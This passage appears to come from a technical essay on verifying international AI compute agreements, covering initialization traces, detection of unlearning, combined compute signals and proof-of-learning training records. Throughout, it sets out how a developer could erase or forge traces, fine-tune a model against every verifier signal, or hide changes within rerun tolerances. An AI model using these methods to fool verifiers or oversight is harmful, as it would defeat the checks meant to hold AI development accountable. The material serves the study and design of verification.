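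The other model is Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. It has the Hopper-era weights of its predecessors, but a small part matches a B200 or B300, so someone created that part separately on a newer kind of chip. An ordinary explanation is that a developer added a component to the trained model, had to fill it with fresh random numbers, and used whatever machine was available.

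If the developer had declared a single run on a single kind of chip, a mixed reading would show that the declaration leaves out a later stage. It would not show that the later stage was a disguise. Most disguises would leave no such sign, because a disguising fine-tune adjusts existing weights and so needs no new starting values.

### What the trace leaves open

An initialization trace shows how the weights were initialized, but not how much training followed. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the developer could truthfully declare the seed, the chips and the date of initialization, and lie only about the number of tokens. A search for the seed would confirm everything the developer said about the start of the run, but would not reveal the false token count.

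The trace fades as training moves the weights further from their starting values, but how fast it fades depends on the learning rate and on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. A long run with low values for both could leave a stronger trace than a short run with high values. To estimate training compute from the strength of the trace, a verifier would need to know how quickly it fades under that developer's settings.

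DePue estimated how many chips each training run used from the 6ND rule (six times parameters times training tokens), not from the trace. The method divides the compute given by the rule by what one chip can do in two or three months at 35% utilization. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and the company disclosed 2,048. For Kimi K3 it gives 2,000 to 3,000, although Antipov reports about 4,500. Owen notes that the study expresses little confidence in these numbers. A more basic flaw for a treaty is that the token count normally comes from the developer.

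The trace is more useful for checking a declared seed. If the developer declares a new initialization and gives the seed, code and type of chip, the verifier can generate the starting weights and check whether the declared model correlates with them. If the model does not, and the developer cannot explain why, the declared origin is probably false.

The verifier could make the same check from the model's behaviour. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, found that even untrained models favour some outputs over others, in a pattern that depends on the seed and persists through training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how to measure this. The verifier runs n inputs through a model g, averages the outputs,

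ḡ = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ)

and lists the entries of ḡ that the model favours most. It then compares the list with that of a second model. A verifier with only the declared model has no second model, but a declared seed would let it make one, by recreating the model as it was before training.

### Can a developer erase or forge the trace?

A disguising fine-tune that didn't target the trace would barely affect it. If the fine-tune changes the weights by 0.5% in directions unrelated to their starting values, a correlation of 0.01 with those values falls by about one part in 80,000. Embedding rows for unused tokens would not change unless the new training text contained those tokens.

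A developer could probably remove the trace with little effort, although DePue's results don't include a test of this. It could overwrite the unused rows with new random numbers, which would not affect the model on ordinary text. Because it knows the true starting values of the other weights, it could subtract what remains of them. Removing a correlation of 0.01 changes a matrix by only 1% of its size, less than some common compression methods do. Rotating the model's internal coordinates, as Zhu and colleagues describe, would also scramble the entries of each row, so a search that relies on their positions would fail.

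A developer who planned ahead could escape the search even more easily, by picking a seed at random from the full range. PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10^19 seeds, so a search of six trillion combinations covers less than one in three million of them, even if it tries only one layout, and would almost certainly miss the developer's seed. A treaty could close this gap by requiring developers to declare their seeds, since checking one declared seed takes almost no computation.

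A developer could also forge the trace. The layout follows a simple formula, so a program can fill a matrix in the Blackwell pattern on any computer. After training, the developer could subtract the real trace and add a small multiple of another seed's starting values, which might make the model look like it descended from a different initialization. But this would change each weight only slightly, so a verifier who later obtained the real parent could still detect the relationship with the gate and up test.

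A missing trace does not prove tampering. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with developer Meituan's statement that it trained the model on other chips. A verifier who treated a missing trace as tampering would wrongly accuse any company that used unusual hardware or an unusual seed.

### Detecting that a model was made to forget

Initialization traces date from before training, while a disguising fine-tune is applied at the end. No study has tried to detect such a fine-tune from the finished model alone, and the closest experiments are on unlearning.

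Unlearning methods usually minimize a loss with two parts:

ℓ = ℓ_forget + λ × ℓ_retain

The first part suppresses the unwanted knowledge, the second preserves everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. A disguising fine-tune could have the same form, with the first part pushing a compute signal toward the declared value.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, asked whether someone who sees only a model's responses can tell that it has been through this. They tested two methods, which differ in the first part of the loss. RMU uses

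ℓ_forget = average of ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the activation inside the model when it reads a forbidden text x, v is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The model learns to replace its internal picture of the text with noise. NPO uses

ℓ_forget = average of −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives the text, π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gave it, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. This loss falls as the model finds the text less and less probable. NPO is the blunter method and damages the model's general behaviour more.

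The researchers applied both methods to Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They gave the original and unlearned versions of each model the same prompts and trained a small neural network to classify which version produced each response. One classifier took the response text as input, and another took the pre-logit activations, which are the last internal values before the model scores each possible next token. Random guessing would be right half the time.

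The hard case was a prompt that had nothing to do with the forgotten subject. For example, an unlearned Yi-34B correctly answered a question about spatial clustering algorithms, with a sensible explanation. Even on such prompts, Chen and colleagues report accuracy above 90%. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a detailed summary of the paper, gives a breakdown that is less flattering to the text classifier:

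| Model after RMU | Prompts used to train the text classifier | Hazardous topics | General exam questions | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half hazardous, half general | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazardous only | 95% | 52% | 55% |
| Yi-34B | Half hazardous, half general | 94% | 96% | 87% |

For Zephyr-7B after RMU, the text classifier was right on only 54% of the exam questions, close to guessing. After NPO, it was right on 99% to 100% of every kind of prompt. Using activations worked better for RMU, with accuracy generally above 90% on unrelated prompts for all four models. So a method that damages the model broadly is easy to detect from its text, but detecting a more careful one may require access to the model's internals.

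To locate the change, the researchers also decomposed the activations with singular value decomposition and compared the two versions along the strongest direction. After NPO, the final layer's activations had clearly shifted. After RMU, the shift appeared in earlier layers instead, close to the weights RMU had changed. In Yi-34B it appeared in several layers, which may be why larger models were easier to detect. A verifier with the weights should therefore examine activations in layers throughout the model, not only the final one.

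### The missing original

In these experiments the classifier learned from the original model, which this verifier lacks. The verifier would have to train the classifier on other models, for which it has both versions, and hope that the classifier works on the declared model. On their conference poster, Chen and colleagues describe the generalization between models as strong. Papernotes reports an exception, in which classifiers trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred poorly, apparently because they had learned features specific to that model.

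Collecting more responses would not solve this problem. Suppose a classifier flags 68% of the responses from an unlearned model and 32% of those from its original. In 1,000 responses from each, it would flag about 680 and 320, give or take about 15, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But an unfamiliar honest model might produce 500 flags because of its writing style, and the verifier could not tell whether 500 was normal for it.

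A bigger difference is which models have to be told apart. The classifier had to distinguish an unlearned model from the same model before unlearning. A treaty verifier has to distinguish a model trained with 10^25 operations and then made worse from a model trained with only 10^24. These two models would predict ordinary text equally badly, so the broad damage that made NPO so easy to detect could look like less training.

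A small-scale experiment could test whether disguise leaves detectable traces besides a higher loss. Researchers would pair small models that have honest training histories with models that had ten times the training and a disguising fine-tune, matching each pair on loss. They would then train a classifier on some pairs and test it on pairs from a different model family, since a verifier would also face models from a family the classifier hadn't seen.

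A verifier may also be able to work out what a fine-tune aimed to suppress. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can fail to produce some knowledge and still show signs that someone removed it. The paper examines the model's loss on individual examples and its gradients, which are the adjustments that training on the example would make. It reports that this identified the forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy in tests on 258 models and four unlearning methods.

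A similar comparison could expose a developer who knew which passages the verifier would use to measure loss and fine-tuned the model to do worse on them. The verifier would write or collect fresh passages of the same kind and measure the loss on both sets. An undisguised model should have about the same loss on both, or slightly lower loss on the known passages if it had seen them in training. A clearly higher loss on the known passages would be hard to explain innocently. This test needs only one checkpoint, but it would miss a disguise that raises the loss on all ordinary text.

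### Letting the model relearn

Detecting broad disguises requires a more active test. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models can appear to forget information that unlearning has only suppressed, and that a very short fine-tune easily restores their original behaviour.

If disguises work the same way, the verifier could fine-tune the declared model on a billion tokens of ordinary text and measure its loss again. A model that was really trained on 2.4 trillion tokens should improve very little, because the extra tokens add only 0.04% to its training. A disguised model might recover much of what it had learned from 24 trillion tokens. The test would take about as much compute as the disguising fine-tune.

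A model whose training was declared honestly may also improve quickly, because a short fine-tune can reverse the rise in loss from conversation training. The verifier should therefore judge the final loss rather than the size of the drop. An honestly declared model would recover to about the level that 10^24 operations can reach. If the loss settles well below that level, the model has had more training than its developer declared, or the developer has a much more efficient way of training. To rule out the second possibility, the verifier would need to know how loss depends on compute for that developer's methods and data.

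The unlearning results make this test promising, but they don't show that it would work on a disguise. Unlearning hides a few subjects and leaves the rest of the model intact, so a short fine-tune has plenty to build on. A disguise that made the model worse at predicting all ordinary text might take longer to reverse. A developer who expected the test could also train the model to resist it, for example by simulating the verifier's fine-tune while training the disguise and penalizing any recovery.

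## Can one fine-tune make every sign of training compute agree?

A developer who wants a model to look less trained will probably start by raising its loss, because that is the sign of compute a verifier is most likely to measure. But training also changes a model in other ways, and a fine-tune that raises the loss may leave those changes in place. The declared 70-billion-parameter model might then predict text like a model trained with 10^24 operations but otherwise resemble one trained with 10^25. A verifier could in principle detect this mismatch using only the declared model, but the signals are noisy, several seem to be correlated, and nobody has tried the test on a disguised model.

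### The curve that honest models follow

Suppose a verifier measures several compute signals on many honest models of the same size. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that 10^24 operations is c = 24. Each signal has a typical value at each c:

sᵢ = fᵢ(c)

With two signals, the verifier can plot loss against the other signal. As c rises, the point (f₁(c), f₂(c)) traces a curve. A fine-tune that changes only the loss moves the model off this curve, to a point that no amount of honest training would produce. The same is true with more signals, except that the curve lies in a space with more dimensions.

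The argument assumes that undisguised models stay close to the curve and that a disguising fine-tune can't move a model from one point on the curve to another. Whether either assumption is true depends on what affects the signals.

### What each signal measures

**Quantization damage.** This is the rise in loss when someone quantizes a model, for example by rounding its weights from 16 bits each to 4. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured it on more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, mostly from Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints throughout training. The fitted formula is

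damage ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits. Early in training, the weights are still moving a lot, so the model tolerates a little rounding. Later they barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the range where training had settled. The paper proposes using the damage to measure how fully trained a model is. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, also found that the damage grows with training data, in a study of more than 465 training runs.

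For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the formula predicts damage of 0.09 after 2.4 trillion training tokens and 0.31 after 24 trillion, a difference that would be easy to see. But the fit used models trained on at most 206 billion tokens, and the paper's own predictions don't quite agree. For a model of this size, a table in the paper gives damage of 0.2 at about 17 trillion tokens, while the formula gives the same damage at about 10 trillion.

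Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the earlier studies mistook the effect of the learning rate for the effect of data. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, often in a short final phase called a cooldown. In SmolLM3, a public 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the cooldown began. When the team trained a 160-million-parameter model for different lengths, up to 100 billion tokens, the short and long runs had about the same damage after a cooldown. For models trained this way, the damage shows that the developer lowered the learning rate but reveals little about how many tokens came before.

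Further training can increase or decrease the signal. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the damage, a stage of general reasoning training greatly increased it, and later assistant training reduced it again.

**Loss on ordinary text.** Loss has the best-established relation to compute, but it flattens as training goes on. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* gives a loss formula for the Pythia models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 2.500 after 2.4 trillion tokens and 2.497 after 24 trillion. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the data behind the formula, so the exact figures mean little. But where the curve is flat, a small error in the loss causes a large error in the compute estimate. A developer can therefore hide a lot of training by raising the loss only slightly, which ordinary conversation training can do by accident.

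**Fragility.** Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer training makes a model easier to damage. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise worsened its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models trained on more tokens. They saw a consequence of this in the public OLMo-1B model. A checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion before conversation training, but worse after it. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo did not show this reversal at up to 3 trillion tokens.

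A verifier that holds a model's weights could run the noise test with little compute. But in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace fragility to the learning rate as well. They estimated each checkpoint's sharpness, which is how quickly the model's predictions change when its weights move. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply during the cooldown. In SmolLM3, the harm from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Neither team tested whether a short fine-tune can make a model less fragile.

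**Weight spectra.** The singular values of a weight matrix W, as opposed to those of a weight difference, also change with training. At initialization they follow a known law for random matrices, and training then stretches the largest values into a long tail. *Diffract* (2026) followed the attention matrices of models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that a tail had already formed after 20 billion tokens. A verifier therefore can't use the tail's presence to distinguish 2.4 trillion training tokens from 24 trillion, and would need a finer measure that keeps changing.

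One candidate sign comes from *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), which reports that a measure of the weight spectrum's tail rose throughout training in two Pythia models. The same measure hardly moved in an image model. Batch size also affects the tail, as *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) showed with networks that had all fitted their training data almost perfectly.

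Such signals can level off early in training. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) measured a related one, an exponent fitted to the scores that two Pythia models give to possible next tokens. The exponent was about 0.2 before training, about 1.5 after 8,000 steps and about 1.6 at the end (step 143,000). It rose by only about 0.1 over the last 18-fold increase in training.

One advantage of spectra for the verifier is that a light fine-tune aimed at the loss will barely change them, because no singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of the weight difference. But a developer who thinks of the spectrum can change it without any training by rescaling the hidden units, so the verifier would have to put the units on a common scale before measuring the spectrum.

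**Memorization.** *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorize individual texts until they reach this capacity. With more data, they memorize particular texts less and learn general patterns. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different family of models, but capacity again grew roughly in proportion to size. A model's total memorization therefore depends mostly on its parameter count, which the verifier already knows.

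Memorization per token could be more useful. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 2.5 × 10^11 bits. That is at most about 0.1 bits per token if it was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and 0.01 if it was trained on 24 trillion. A verifier could estimate this by checking how much better the model predicts its training passages than fresh passages of the same kind. But the developer has to supply the training passages, and could train the model on them again just before handing it over. Models retain recent examples best, so this would raise the estimate and make the training set look smaller.

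### Measuring the disagreement

To combine the signals, the verifier turns each one into an estimate of compute, xᵢ, with a typical error σᵢ found from honest models. It then finds the single value that best explains them all, giving more weight to the more precise signals:

ĉ = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

The remaining disagreement is

Q = Σ (xᵢ − ĉ)²/σᵢ²

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, Q for an honest model follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are signals.

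Here is an invented example with three signals:

| Signal | Compute estimate (log₁₀ operations) | Distance from best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 24.0 | −0.37 |
| Quantization damage | 24.1 | −0.27 |
| Weight spectrum | 25.0 | +0.63 |

The best fit to the three estimates is 24.37. If each estimate has an error of 0.2, Q is 15.2 and the p-value is about 0.0005. If each has an error of 0.5, Q is 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.3, which is no evidence that the estimates disagree.

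So the test depends on how precise the signals are, and an error of 0.2 looks optimistic. Under the fitted formula, the verifier must predict an honest model's quantization damage to within about 27% to get an error of 0.2. If a developer's choice of learning rate doubles the damage, the estimated number of tokens rises 3.7-fold, an error of 0.57. And if Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues are right about cooldowns, some models' quantization damage gives almost no information about how many tokens they were trained on.

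The calculation also assumed that the three errors are independent. Loss and quantization damage probably aren't, because a cooldown lowers the loss and raises the damage, and both changes look like more training. Fragility would rise too. When errors are correlated, the verifier has to replace the simple sum with

Q = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r lists the distances from the best fit and Σ is now the table of variances and covariances, which the verifier must also use in finding the best fit. Suppose the errors in loss and quantization damage have a correlation of 0.8. With errors of 0.2, Q falls from 15.2 to 12.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.002, four times higher than before. With errors of 0.5, the p-value rises to 0.37. The first two signals agree partly because they respond to the same thing, so together they count for less against the third.

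Ignoring the correlation can also hurt an honest developer. A model trained with 10^24 operations might have had an unusually thorough cooldown, so that loss and quantization damage both indicate 10^24.6 operations while the spectrum indicates 10^24.0. With errors of 0.2 in the exponent, the formula that assumes independent errors gives a p-value just under 0.05, and the one that accounts for the correlation gives 0.09. A verifier using the first formula and a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag the model.

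Correlation between signals can also strengthen the evidence. If the spectrum and the quantization damage normally rose and fell together, a gap of 0.9 between them would be more surprising than if they were unrelated. So the verifier has to measure how the signals vary together in honest models, which takes many more models than measuring each error separately.

### Honest models that leave the curve

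The curve comes from models that were trained in familiar ways and whose training history wasn't disguised, but developers keep changing how they train. Better data or a better algorithm lets a model reach a given loss with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Outsiders already misjudge compute because of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much compute its models take to train. Most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

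If efficiency shifted every signal by the same amount, the model would stay on the curve and the verifier would misread its compute. A developer could be accused of disguising the model if the signals shifted by different amounts. Better data, for example, might lower the loss without changing the spectrum. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models that reached similar loss with different peak learning rates, and a higher rate led to less damage from quantization. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which some developers do routinely, also reduced the damage.

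Reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability without a matching drop in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A verifier who used benchmark results as another sign of training compute would have found that they disagreed widely with o3's pretraining loss, even though nobody had disguised the model.

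Long reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute without affecting the raw checkpoint. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 operations per parameter for each token the model writes during this stage: two to write it, two to score it with a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1.4 trillion such tokens would take about 10^24 operations. A developer could then truthfully declare twice the compute estimated from the raw checkpoint's signals.

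Distilled and pruned models are also likely to fall off the curve. A distilled student may reach a lower loss than its own training would normally allow, and a pruned model's weights were trained as part of a larger network. The verifier would need a separate curve for each type, or at least enough honest examples to know how far such models usually fall from the original curve. For a new architecture, there might be no honest examples to compare with.

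Even the ordinary curve is hard to draw from public information. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares the training compute of several small models, but with qualifications. One figure covers a single stage of training on code, another leaves out earlier pretraining, and the estimate for Qwen3.5 uses the token count reported for Qwen3. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists no disclosed token count for Mistral 7B and only an upper figure of 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5. The losses that developers publish may not be comparable either. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki raised this problem about comparing perplexity across companies.

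A verifier under an agreement could do better by asking for the developer's recipe and training small models with it. If the developer says its data or cooldown explains an odd reading, the small models should show the same oddity. The verifier would still have to assume that the pattern holds at full size.

### Training against all the signals at once

A developer who knows the verifier's signals can include every one of them in the disguising fine-tune:

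ℓ = ℓ_use + Σ λᵢ (sᵢ − fᵢ(24))²

The first part keeps the model useful, and the second pulls each signal toward its typical value at 10^24 operations, with a strength set by λᵢ. Five signals put only five conditions on 70 billion weights, so some setting of the weights probably satisfies them all. But a short fine-tune might not reach it, and the model might not still be useful afterwards.

A simpler method might be enough. The developer could raise the learning rate again and train on ordinary text for a while, which would probably undo part of the cooldown. Loss should then rise, while quantization damage and fragility should fall, and all three changes would make the model look less trained. The developer could also skip fine-tuning and hand over a checkpoint from before the cooldown. SmolLM3's checkpoints from before its cooldown had higher loss and less quantization damage. It is unclear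 whether either trick could imitate a tenfold difference in compute, but because such tricks are possible, agreement among these signals is weak evidence of honesty.

The verifier can respond by giving every model the same cooldown before measuring them. This would resemble the relearning test for suppressed knowledge, with the learning rate lowered to nearly zero at the end. It could reverse the trick and remove some of the honest variation between developers' schedules. A cooldown lasting a tenth of the declared 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 10^23 operations, so the verifier would want to test whether a much shorter one works.

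**Held-back signals.** The verifier can also keep some of its signals secret, so the developer has to guess what else will be measured. The weight spectrum in the worked example shows what happens if the developer guesses wrong. To get the most from a secret signal, the verifier should decide in advance to compare it with the average of the others. Suppose the developer has moved nine known signals to 24.0, and a tenth, secret one is still at 25.0. With independent errors of 0.2, the overall Q is 22.5 and the p-value is about 0.007, because the nine matching signals dilute the discrepancy in the tenth. Comparing the secret signal directly with the average of the rest gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

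But a secret signal is useful only if the disguise leaves it in place. Fragility would be a poor choice if the developer had already reversed the cooldown to reduce quantization damage, since fragility and quantization damage both seem to depend on sharpness. Even a partial shift in the secret signal can hide the disagreement. If the spectrum in the worked example had drifted to 24.5 as a side effect, Q would drop to 3.5 and the p-value would be 0.17, even with errors of 0.2. The signal also becomes less secret as inspectors change jobs and developers learn which models failed.

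A fine-tune that satisfies many conditions may damage the model, and a developer might give up if the damage were large enough. As with the suppressed ancestry scores, a higher loss would not deter the developer. The damage would have to make the model less useful, for example by worsening its answers after the usual assistant training.

That loss affects only the copy the developer hands over, so a developer who can keep the original and sell access to it loses nothing. The agreement would have to let the verifier confirm that the declared model is the one in use, for example by checking a hash of the weights on the developer's servers. Even then, the developer could try to reverse the disguise after the inspection. If a billion tokens of ordinary text are enough for the verifier to restore what the model had learned, they are enough for the developer too. The verifier would therefore have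 to inspect the model again later or require the developer to declare every later fine-tune.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model is trained with a known, large amount of compute and then fine-tuned so that several compute signals fit a smaller amount. Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists proposals including monitoring computing power, checking training transcripts, and using tamper-resistant hardware.

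The closest research treats trained weights as data. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) tracked training from the weights of tiny networks, one of which had a hidden layer of 10 units. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) used simple weight statistics to predict the performance of ResNet-18 image models. Neither study involved a developer trying to mislead the prediction. Large collections of models trained under varied conditions are expensive to make, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out, and this may be one reason the experiment hasn't been done.

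It would still be affordable at a small scale. Three teams could extend the paired comparison suggested earlier for training a classifier, using billion-parameter models:

1. The training team produces 30 honest models with several recipes, using between 1.2 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^21 operations each. The judging team receives them with their true compute and works out the curve, the errors and the correlations.
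2. The training team produces 20 more models at 1.2 × 10^20 operations and 20 at 1.2 × 10^21, pairing them by recipe. Some of these recipes are new to the judges.
3. The disguising team fine-tunes the 20 larger models to look like the smaller ones. The smaller models get an honest fine-tune of the same length, so that the presence of a fine-tune gives nothing away.
4. The judges receive all 40 in random order, each with a declaration of 1.2 × 10^20 operations. They must fix their formula and threshold before they see any of them.

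All the pretraining would take at most about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.6% of the compute in a single 10^25-operation run. The teams could then reuse the pretrained models and repeat the last two steps, changing what the disguising team knows. In one round, it would know only that the judges measure loss. In another it would know every signal but one, and in a third it would know them all. After each round, the training team would give the disguised models ordinary assistant training and measure how much ability they had lost and how much of it a short fine-tune restored.

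The comparison between rounds matters most. If the judges succeed only when they keep a signal secret from the disguising team, any agreement based on this test would have to protect that secret for its whole duration. If the judges fail even with a secret signal, the signals are too noisy or too closely linked for disagreements between them to be useful, at least at this size. A success would have to be repeated on larger models before anyone relied on it, because a 70-billion-parameter model gives the disguising team 70 times as many weights to adjust.

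## Would a record of training expose an undeclared fine-tune?

A verifier that could check the training run itself would not have to estimate compute from the finished model. Suppose an agreement requires the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model to save a checkpoint after every 10 billion tokens and immediately publish its hash. Publishing the hash commits the developer to those weights. The declared run of 2.4 trillion tokens is then divided into 240 segments. The developer also keeps the checkpoints, the training data in the order it was used, the code and the random seeds.

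To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. One rerun takes 4.2 × 10^21 operations, about 0.4% of the declared run.

The developer in this example has secretly trained the model on 24 trillion tokens and disguised it, and now needs a record of 2.4 trillion tokens that ends in the disguised weights. If the record starts before the disguising fine-tune, the fine-tune has to appear in one of three ways:

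- **A declared segment.** The verifier can read the data, measure the loss before and after, and ask what the segment was for.
- **A gap.** If the record stops before the fine-tune, the last published hash doesn't match the declared model. Checking this takes no training at all.
- **A segment that doesn't reproduce.** If the developer fills the gap with an invented segment, a rerun leads to different weights.

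Publishing the hashes during training prevents the developer from inventing the record afterwards, but a developer who has already finished the secret run could still release false hashes on a believable schedule. Such a record might contain only one false segment, and rerunning ten segments chosen at random would have a 4% chance of including it. The verifier therefore needs to check every segment with a method that takes less computation than rerunning it.

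### Early designs

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed logging checkpoints and the order of the data so that a verifier could rerun chosen steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is a logged checkpoint, xᵢ the data that came next, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε a tolerance for small differences in results between computers.

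Jia and colleagues wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model, and to catch hired workers who skipped the work. Their analysis suggests that forging a training log by running training backwards takes at least as much computation as training. That deters someone who has stolen a model, but the developer here has already used ten times the declared compute and might be willing to use more to forge a log. A developer under a compute limit also has to prove that it did no more than a certain amount of training, while an owner only has to prove a minimum.

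Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. Some made fake data so that a rerun from one chosen checkpoint would lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described an attack that falsified only a modest share of the checkpoints, exploiting the fact that a verifier has enough computing power for only a small number of reruns.

Shavit's monitoring design requires the developer to match each chip snapshot to a training record that reproduces it. This check would be more likely to expose the secret training run than the fine-tune that disguises it. On 1,000 H100 chips at 35% of peak speed, a secret run of 10^25 operations would take about 11 months, so the chips would log many snapshots that don't match the declared run. The billion-token fine-tune would take about 20 minutes and could easily fall between snapshots. Shavit's design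 also excludes small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models.

### Testing whether a model has just seen the declared data

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, introduced a check cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on the tendency of models to overfit briefly to whatever they have just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define

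memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The held-out text is similar material that the developer kept out of training. If the developer trained on a segment's data, memorization of that data should peak at the checkpoint immediately after that segment.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. On average, the model memorized each segment of the training data most strongly at the matching checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in public Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones.

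The test can also put an upper bound on the share of declared data that a developer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorization of each passage rose during the segment, and finds the level that 10% of held-out passages fall below. About 10% of skipped passages should fall below it too, since the model wasn't trained on either group. If only 2% of the declared passages do, the developer skipped at most 2/10, or 20%, of them. In the GPT-2 experiments, this bound was close to the true share for honest segments, and it distinguished them from segments where the developer had skipped even a small share.

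In the most relevant experiment, Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 training runs, switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. A developer would do this to join an innocent record to a secretly trained model. The weights jumped by an unusual amount, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of data from the earlier segments. The researchers also tried to hide a jump by inserting a series of checkpoints, each a weighted average of the two checkpoints at the ends of the jump. These kept the loss curve smooth but failed the memorization test.

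Undeclared additions are harder to catch. When the researchers secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, the memorization test did not detect it, because a verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about. The addition did make the weights move further than usual, as did adding only 5% of text from a different source. A rerun could then confirm the problem. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small additions and small changes to the weights, and that a developer might shrink a suspicious jump by secretly lowering the learning rate.

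A disguising fine-tune is an addition of this kind. Memorization is also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. A disguise would normally be applied then, so the verifier should always rerun the last segment. A developer who expected this could apply the disguise earlier, but the 10 billion tokens of ordinary training that followed might undo it in the same way as the relearning test.

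With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For a declared run of 10^24 operations, that is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the same compute as three reruns. Any reruns take additional compute. The verifier also needs access to confidential data and weights.

### What can hide in the tolerance

Rerunning training rarely reproduces a checkpoint exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Different chips add in different orders because they divide the work differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows that models trained on three kinds of Nvidia chip diverged despite having the same software, seed and deterministic settings.

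Choi and colleagues therefore accept a rerun if its error is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average of ‖Ŵ − W_start‖ and ‖W − W_start‖

Here W is the logged checkpoint at the end of the segment, Ŵ is the result of the rerun, and W_start is the checkpoint at its start.

Suppose a segment changes the weights by 1% of their size and the verifier accepts errors of up to 10% of that change. The developer can then add an undeclared change of nearly 0.1% of the weights' size. A disguise that needs a 0.5% change would fail in one segment but could pass if the developer spread it over six. Each rerun starts from the logged checkpoint, which already contains the earlier undeclared changes, so they don't add to the error measured in later segments.

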